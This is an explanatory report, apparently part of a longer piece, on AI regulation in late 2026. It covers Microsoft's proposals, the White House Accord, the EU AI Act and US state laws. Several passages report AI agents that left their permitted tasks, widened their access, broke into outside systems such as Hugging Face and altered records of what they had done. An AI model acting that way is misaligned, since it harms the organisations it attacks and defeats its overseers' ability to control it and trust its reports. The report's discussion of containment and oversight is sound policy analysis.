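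According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft's Code also rules out communication that humans can't plainly understand, both in a model's own reasoning and in messages between agents. This is meant to let researchers or automatic systems monitor them.

Much of this matches what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's agents left their permitted task, widened their access and altered records. But OpenAI had not wanted them to do so either. Writing a rule against such behaviour is much easier than training a model to follow it under pressure, and Microsoft had not yet trained any of its current models on the Code.

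Microsoft's first tests are also fairly modest. They cover 15 basic behaviours, which Microsoft breaks down into features that can be scored. In one scenario, a model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has already completed. The published examples are artificial conversations produced with one of Microsoft's own models. They may show whether a model understands the rules, but they are very different from hundreds of agents working together for days. Microsoft seems to have been aware of this gap, because it asked in the consultation how situations with several agents should affect the Code.

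Its other questions included where the language was too loose to evaluate and how to define "human flourishing" more concretely. The consultation was to last six weeks, so it was still open when Smith spoke to the BBC. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027.

The Code is less tentative about AI consciousness and rights. Microsoft's draft declares its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea of giving models rights. One practical reason, quoted by ITPro, is that training models to imitate conscious states makes them harder to contain and control. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude, by contrast, says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status.

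The Code has no legal force, Microsoft can rewrite it, and as a draft it was hardly even a voluntary commitment yet. Microsoft did write that it would accept less general, less autonomous or less capable models for the sake of safety. That promise was fairly easy to make in September 2026, when Microsoft had no frontier model to hold back, but it will be harder to keep if the company meets its aim of building one by 2027.

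### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the incidents on 29 September by hosting the industry's leaders at the White House for a private lunch and the signing of the Accord. Six of them signed it alongside him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

The one-page text calls for four layers of checks at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. First, the company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is plainly a response to the summer's events. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external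 auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the process.

The external auditor is the most substantial of these promises, because it lets an outsider examine the controls. But each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires those audits and can punish an auditor who covers up a fraud. The Accord sets no penalties and no deadline for auditors to start work. Its four layers do not include a report to a regulator, a warning to victims or a government examination before release.

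The signatories left open the possibility of a law. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps," they wrote, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. They said they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them, and they agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

Trump called the document "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, described it as voluntary. Asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. He also said he was considering a committee of ten to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain its powers.

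David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote approvingly that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because a company earns trust through safety. Zuckerberg saw the Accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Amodei signed too, but stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". That reservation carries some weight coming from a signatory. Basu more bluntly summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

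That last part looked weakest on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had something like the Accord's second layer, because its staff noticed problems and raised them, but nobody could make the executives listen. A board committee might do that, but the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to make sure it does.

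Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella attended the meeting, as did leaders from Amazon, AMD and Palantir, who also left without signing. Microsoft does not appear to have joined later. It may have stayed out because the Accord is aimed at companies that develop frontier models and Microsoft had not yet built one, though Nvidia signed and is known mainly for its chips. When Smith called for binding rules two weeks later, his company had not made the voluntary promises that six others had.

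## 8 to 13 October 2026: what Smith said, and what Microsoft stands to gain

Smith had been comparing AI with milk for more than two years. At a trade fair in Barcelona in February 2024, he asked whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't be regulated at least as much as a carton of milk, according to *AI will revolutionise our lives like nothing since the printing press* (Brown, 2024). When he returned to the comparison in October 2026, he could also point to break-ins by rogue AI agents that summer.

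### Four statements in six days

Smith's first interview, with the British broadcaster ITV, most likely took place on Thursday 8 October, the date SMARTmania gives. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* dates it to Friday 9 October. But Engadget may have mixed up two interviews, because it also credits ITV for remarks about London and Washington that other outlets took from the BBC.

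Smith told ITV that governments should be able to shut down AI systems in the way they ground aircraft. An aviation regulator that suspects a fault can ground every aircraft of that type without the airlines' agreement. Governments would need a similar legal power over AI companies. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it had to use export controls to do so.

He also said that an AI developer should be legally liable if it was negligent and someone misused its system to cause catastrophic damage. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and people in Britain and the United States can already sue over it. The proposal might therefore change little unless a law spelled out what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

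On Saturday 10 October, Satya Nadella published a long post on X about how to contain AI systems. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, according to The Indian Express. He compared this to an emergency brake and said that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

Nadella's main idea was to separate a model's ability to do intelligent work from its authority to act. He wanted businesses to treat every powerful model as a potential insider risk, much as a bank guards against its own employees. An agent handling a company's invoices, for example, could recommend a payment, but ordinary software would approve or block it using fixed limits that the agent could not change.

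Business Today lists seven principles from the post:

1. A business should not rely on one model for critical outcomes, or let a model be the only checker of its own work.
2. Every meaningful action by a model should leave a record that people can read and nobody can tamper with.
3. Testing should cover failures, attacks and unusual situations as well as routine tasks.
4. The business should control what a model can access and do, by means that the model cannot alter.
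5. The system under examination should not control the evidence that auditors use to examine it.
6. An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task, and the industry should agree on standards for containment.
7. After a failure, the people affected should get timely information, and organisations should share what went wrong and which controls failed.

The second and fifth principles respond fairly directly to the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents altered records of what they had done. Nadella also warned against using one opaque model to watch another. He wanted models to show their reasoning but didn't think businesses could rely on it, because the reasoning a model writes out may not match how it reached its answer.

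Nadella wrote mainly for businesses that use AI. Like Smith's proposals, his principles include a brake and the disclosure of incidents, but he asked for industry standards rather than government approval of new models.

The BBC interview came next. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it came out on Sunday 11 October on the Big Boss Interview podcast, presented by Will Bain. Reuters and others date the interview to the 12th, probably because they worked from the BBC's written article. In the interview, Smith set out all three proposals together and called government evaluation before release the biggest and most important. He also argued for British leadership and said that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety".

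On Tuesday 13 October, Smith briefed reporters in Dublin on the eve of an international AI summit. According to NDTV's *"Act With Urgency"*, he said companies had to do more about safety and that it was time for governments to do more too. He also compared the duty to tell victims with existing law, which requires a business that loses consumers' data in a security breach to let them know. He thought the same logic should apply to people harmed by an AI agent.

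Smith and Nadella described the brake in different ways. Smith spoke to ITV about governments shutting systems down. He told the BBC that the brake should sit with the companies that run the models and in the cloud infrastructure underneath, and in Dublin he spoke of brakes that users could activate. Nadella wrote of "an authorised person". One system could include all of these, but a law would have to specify who may stop what, and whose decision counts when they disagree.

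Microsoft does not seem to have published a written version of the October proposals. The *Responsible AI* section of its policy blog lists three posts from October 2026, all about education and AI literacy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, which came out about six weeks before the interviews, describes the company's own incident response programme and its work with government evaluators, but does not set out a draft law. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft described its licensing scheme in enough detail for critics to say who would struggle to comply.

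### Why promises were not enough

Across these interviews, Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents have escaped human control and broken into other people's systems.
2. The most capable models put the world's cybersecurity at risk.
3. Responsible companies will keep their voluntary commitments, but less responsible companies may not.
4. Voluntary commitments are therefore necessary but insufficient, and governments need to add binding rules.

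TVN24's *Wiceprezes Microsoftu* gives the first two points as Smith's reasons for starting work on regulation now. Good evidence supports both. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by their own agents, and Anthropic had held back Mythos in the spring because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Defenders also benefit from this ability, but they may not repair their systems in time.

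The third point fits the events of 2026 less well. Smith worried mainly about companies less responsible than those that had signed the Accord, but the best-known incidents of the summer came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed it. Neither company broke the Accord, because the incidents happened before it. But the incidents show that a company can want to behave well, employ many safety researchers and still lose control of an agent. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning and decided not to stop the test. A rule requiring outside scrutiny would therefore be useful for responsible companies too, which makes the case for binding rules somewhat stronger than Smith made it.

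Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that a law would work better. A careless developer could move to a country without the rules, or publish a model's weights before anyone examined it. Smith's answer was to ask for global rules. His argument gives governments a reason to try, but it doesn't include a way to bring in a country that would rather stay out.

Smith's tone was milder than the washing machine line might suggest. "Let's speak calmly, maybe even softly, but firmly," he told the BBC, according to ITPro. He did not criticise Trump publicly, and he accepted in the ITV interview that the president was right not to want to hold back innovation. He called the Accord a good and necessary step and said Microsoft would be glad to sign it, which is a little odd because Nadella had attended the White House meeting and left without signing.

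He also told ITV that he did not consider AI an existential threat today, though he thought it best to deal with the problem before it got worse. The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026), an article from the Dublin summit, reports his forecast in its headline. So his case for regulation did not depend on a belief that AI might soon wipe out humanity or most people's jobs.

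### Whether the rules would suit Microsoft

The Straits Times describes a debate about whether executives who called for slower AI development had other motives, such as keeping their companies' lead, heading off a harsher government response or cutting back on very high spending. Smith asked for safety rules, not a slowdown, but the first two motives could also apply to him. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) reports that he had already openly stated another motive in July, the need for rules that businesses can plan around.

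Microsoft's most direct interest is in the brake. If the law required cloud providers to be able to stop an AI system, Azure would become part of the safety arrangements for its customers' models. Microsoft could afford to build the controls, while a small data centre operator might not. A company that ran models on its own computers would have to build its own brake, and might find it easier to rent from Azure. But Microsoft would face blame if its brake failed, and a large claim for damages if the brake stopped a hospital's system by mistake.

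Microsoft also sells the kind of oversight that Nadella recommended. It has a large security business, and in November 2025 it announced Agent 365, a product that lets companies keep a register of their AI agents, limit what the agents can reach and monitor what they do. Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model also suits Microsoft, which sells models from several developers through Azure. He wrote that "a model provider's assurances" do not relieve a business of responsibility, which gives the business a reason to buy controls from someone else. This is sensible security advice, and Microsoft would probably make money if people followed it.

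The effect of pre-release approval is harder to predict. Microsoft hoped to have state-of-the-art models of its own by 2027. If approval delayed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the meantime, Microsoft would have more time to catch up. But Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI, as a shareholder and as a supplier. In November 2025 it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure. Delays to these companies' best models could therefore cost Microsoft money. The rule might also be in force by the time Microsoft had a frontier model ready, in which case that model would need approval too.

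Smith's remark on liability seems more convenient for Microsoft. He put the responsibility on the company that develops the AI, and most of the frontier models Microsoft sold in October 2026 came from other developers. A victim might reasonably also want to sue the company that sold the system, or the one that gave an agent too much access.

The most familiar objection is the cost of compliance. The Arabic news site Arab48 points out that start-ups and other small companies may struggle with such burdens. Much of the cost does not shrink with the size of the company, because a developer with ten employees still needs lawyers, security staff and someone to deal with the evaluators. If this came to $10 million a year, Microsoft could cover it with about 15 minutes' revenue, since it took in about $1 billion a day in the September quarter. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would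 have to spend half of it. This is one way the regulatory capture that Kahn discussed in 2023 can happen, even if nobody in government intends it.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Anthropic's framework for regulation, published in June 2026, would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Most start-ups would fall far below these thresholds.

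But a spending threshold could exempt some of the companies Smith was most worried about, since those less responsible than the leaders may include small ones. If training becomes cheaper, a developer below the threshold could produce a model as dangerous as those that alarmed people in 2026. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover this developer, but it would bring back the compliance costs for small firms. Smith does not appear to have said which developers the rules should cover.

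### How Microsoft treated earlier bills

A company's record on actual legislation is better evidence of what it wants than its general support for regulation, and Microsoft's record is mixed.

The closest precedent is facial recognition. Smith publicly asked for laws on it in 2018, and in March 2020 Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed one with the company's support. The main sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee. The law required public agencies to report on how they used the technology and, in most cases, to obtain a warrant before using it to track people. It also required suppliers to open their software to independent tests. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium on government use. Microsoft had therefore helped to pass a law that imposed duties on suppliers like itself but kept the government market open to them.

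TIME reported in June 2023 that Microsoft and Google had lobbied to lighten the burden of the EU's AI Act on large AI providers. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. This is close to the opposite of what Smith told ITV about liability in 2026. Microsoft had already moved some way towards that later position by May 2023, when it called for licences for developers in its blueprint. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

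The US Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, publicly criticised the idea of such a ban that month. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill containing it. A company can oppose fifty different state laws and support one national law without contradicting itself, but the ban would have blocked the state laws and put no comparable federal safety rules in their place.

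Reports of Smith's October statements do not connect them to any particular bill. Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress by early November. The draft includes incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. Anthropic has its own interests, and the draft would override some state laws, but critics can at least examine its definitions and exceptions. If Smith had published something similar, readers could more easily judge how far Microsoft was prepared to go.

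### Microsoft's own security failure

Smith was asking other companies to report incidents promptly and submit to outside examination. Microsoft had done both badly a few years earlier, in a case that did not involve rogue agents.

In spring 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's online e-mail service. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the credentials used to access accounts. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but another flaw made it work on government and business accounts too. The hackers read the e-mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, across 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

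The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft. It could do so because it paid for a more expensive service with detailed activity logs, which many other customers did not have. Microsoft later made more of these logs available at no extra charge. This is a good reason to ask whether, under any future rule on AI oversight, customers would get the necessary records as standard or have to buy them.

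The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft should have retired the old key years before. But it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after doing so manually caused a major outage, and it had no automatic system to warn staff about old ones.

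The Board also criticised how Microsoft explained the theft. In September 2023 the company said in a post that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. Microsoft later found no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, about four months later, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

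Smith testified for Microsoft before the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024. He accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report and said Microsoft would act on all the recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and expanded its Secure Future Initiative, which it had begun in November 2023. By September 2024 it had moved the signing keys for its main login systems into specialised hardware that replaces them automatically. These changes address the specific weakness the hackers used. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the company's culture changed as much.

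The Board can no longer check, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

This history weakens Smith's claim that responsible companies can be trusted to keep their promises, since he would presumably count Microsoft among them. But it also supports his proposals, because Microsoft corrected its statement only after persistent questions from a body it did not choose or pay. AI developers may need the same kind of independent questioning.

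### What a motive can tell us

Microsoft has an interest in AI regulation, but its proposals may still be good. A smoke alarm maker gains from a law that requires alarms in every house, and the alarms still save lives. One would want to check that the law allows any working alarm, including those of competitors, and doesn't require more alarms than a house needs.

Microsoft's motives are a reason to read the details of any AI law closely. A rule on brakes should work with any cloud provider and with a company's own computers, so that customers don't have to choose Azure to comply. Incident reporting should cover companies that sell or host a model as well as those that develop it. Microsoft should have no say over who evaluates its models.

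## Milk, washing machines and AI: which safety rules applied in October 2026

Smith told Fortune that people buy a carton of milk without worrying because "we know that there is a safety floor", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*. A safety floor is a minimum standard that every product on sale has to meet. In October 2026, milk and washing machines both had one, though governments enforce the two very differently. AI had part of one in some places and almost none in others.

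### Milk

In the United States, the states regulate milk, mostly by adopting a model code called the Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, which the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. Milk reaches the shop in these steps:

1. A dairy farm obtains a permit before it sells any milk. Inspectors normally visit at least once every six months.
2. The farmer cools the milk to 7°C or below within two hours of milking. It may contain at most 100,000 bacteria per millilitre.
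3. The dairy plant, which also needs a permit, tests every tanker load for antibiotics and may not use a load that fails.
4. The plant pasteurises the milk by heating it to at least 72°C for 15 seconds, or to 63°C for 30 minutes.
5. The pasteurised milk may contain at most 20,000 bacteria per millilitre, of which no more than 10 may be coliforms, a group that indicates contamination. Officials take samples at least four times every six months and suspend the permit if three of the last five exceed a limit.

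The EU and Britain use the same temperatures and the same limit for raw cow's milk. An authority must approve a dairy before it starts work. If a bad batch gets out, the company usually recalls it voluntarily, but British authorities can order a recall, and the FDA has been able to do so since 2011.

Smith's remark that every carton is subject to inspection is a little imprecise, since inspectors check farms, plants and samples. Pasteurisation rules also have exceptions. England, for example, lets registered farms sell raw milk directly to consumers with a warning on the label.

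Still, the minimum standard for milk is solid, largely because scientists understand the hazard. They know which bacteria in milk make people ill and how much heat kills those bacteria, and two competent laboratories testing the same sample will get roughly the same count.

### Washing machines

The EU and Britain do not require government approval for an ordinary washing machine. Their laws set general goals, chiefly that electrical equipment must not endanger people, animals or property. Committees of engineers from manufacturers, laboratories and public bodies then write the technical standards. The international standard for washing machines covers several matters, including electric shock, overheating and whether the door stays locked while the drum spins.

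The manufacturer tests its own design and does not have to use an independent laboratory. It keeps a file of the results, signs a declaration that the machine complies with the law and adds the CE mark. If the manufacturer follows the recognised standard, the authorities presume that the machine meets the law's goals.

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for washing machines. Manufacturers generally pay an independent laboratory to certify their machines because large retailers expect it.

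Governments do most of their safety work after washing machines go on sale. They buy and test machines, follow up complaints and can order recalls. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities about dangerous defects. In 2016 Samsung recalled about 2.8 million washing machines in the United States because the top could come off during a spin, and one person suffered a broken jaw. In Britain, Whirlpool announced a recall of up to 519,000 machines in late 2019 because an overheating door lock could start a fire. Both companies' machines had reached the market in the normal way, so the rules had not kept dangerous machines out of people's homes, though they did require the companies to deal with them.

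### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
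- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they fall under the Act's strictest rules. Those rules cover models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks.

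The main test for this class is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. A developer using 10,000 chips that each did 10^15 useful operations a second would reach it in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

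These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before Smith's BBC interview. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

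The Act does not require a model to be approved before release. But under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may fine the developer if it does not comply. This is fairly close to the power to recall a washing machine.

The technical standards are less advanced. Until a European standard for general-purpose models exists, developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

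Enforcement also depends on staff. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, had 145 people in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff to the office, but this depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By 9 October the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents'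 attacks on other organisations, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Those attacks happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers dispute whether it applies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official replied that the rules do not cover testing but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal fights.

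The exemption seems to fit the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack better than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to launch that week. The Commission may also have a second argument. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If neither argument works, the Act has a serious gap, because developers may run their most capable models internally for months.

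### What the EU postponed

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. An independent body must also check some systems before they are sold. These requirements resemble ordinary product safety law more than the rules for general-purpose models do.

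None of this applied in October 2026. In July the EU postponed most of it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products like lifts or medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. The EU had set goals in law, as it has for washing machines, but engineers had not finished the standards manufacturers would follow to meet them.

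The same regulation narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only improves convenience or performance does not qualify, so using AI to choose a programme would not make a washing machine high-risk.

Other parts of the Act did apply. Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, began in February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users they are AI and companies have had to label deepfakes, with fines again of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These rules are useful, but they would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a server.

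### California, New York and other states

California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists its main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

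SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take almost four months to perform that many operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Early proposals would have required independent audits and an emergency brake for certain AI systems, but the final law contains neither, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Another change, more relevant to the events of summer 2026, dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Developers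 instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

A developer can face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law therefore makes some voluntary promises binding, though the developer still decides how much to promise. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

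New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was not yet in force when Smith spoke. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will require developers to file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish documents on how they manage risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

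The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version replaced the original's second threshold, a training cost above $100 million, with California's two levels. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's Department of Financial Services will also have the power to write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power may matter more than the size of the fines, since the department could fill in details that the legislature left open.

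Other states have passed different kinds of AI law. Texas, for instance, bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

### Attempts to override the states

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by October 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the same gap in early December. The Trump administration had instead spent much of the year trying to limit what states could do about AI.

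On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development but keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws.

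Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that the president cannot abolish state laws by order. The argument is strong, because under the US constitution valid federal law overrides state law, and the threat of lawsuits does not turn a president's order into law. The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

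Congress was considering federal duties for AI developers in exchange for limits on the states' powers. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On 23 July the same two members followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

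After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan released an outline of a bill that would set national minimum rules and leave stronger state laws in force. Trahan had not published the full text, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

### China and Britain

Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public AI services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company usually has to complete this process before launching a chatbot, which comes close to pre-release approval. China has also required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025.

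China's technical standard sets numerical limits somewhat like those for milk. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. But the standard deals mainly with content, including content the government considers politically harmful. A model could pass and still break into another company's servers if someone connected it to the right tools. The filing rules also exempt models not offered to the public. Authorities can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and can fine it under separate cybersecurity and data laws.

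Britain had no dedicated AI statute. It relied on voluntary testing by AISI and any older laws that applied. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the existing system proved insufficient, according to The Straits Times.

### Older laws that cover AI

Data protection law applies to AI products. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act does for general-purpose models. Britain has a similar law. These laws cover only personal data, so an AI agent that stole only computer code might not break them.

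The EU has also used its law on online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images connected with the chatbot Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Computer misuse law fits rogue agents badly because it depends on human intent. Britain's main hacking offence requires that a person intended to get into a computer and knew they had no permission. The US equivalent also requires intentional access. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank. But OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI committed the offence.

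Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product, often without having to prove negligence. A new EU directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. But it applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. American courts are still deciding how far product liability law applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

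### The three products compared

| | Milk | Washing machine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Governments, with numerical limits | Governments set goals and expert committees write technical standards | EU: the AI Act, with a voluntary code in place of a standard. California: largely the developer. China: the government, mainly for content |
| Check before sale | Permit or approval for the farm or dairy | The manufacturer's own tests in the EU and Britain, usually independent certification in the United States | Developer's own assessment in the EU and California. Security assessment and filing for many public services in China |
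| Inspection | Regular visits and samples | Spot checks and complaints | EU: the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. California: no routine inspection |
| Recall power | Yes | Yes | EU: the Commission can request a recall and fine a company that refuses. No dedicated power in Britain or in US federal law |
| Penalty | Loss of permit in the United States, an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison in England | Up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations in the United States | EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. California: up to $1 million per violation |

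### How far Smith was right

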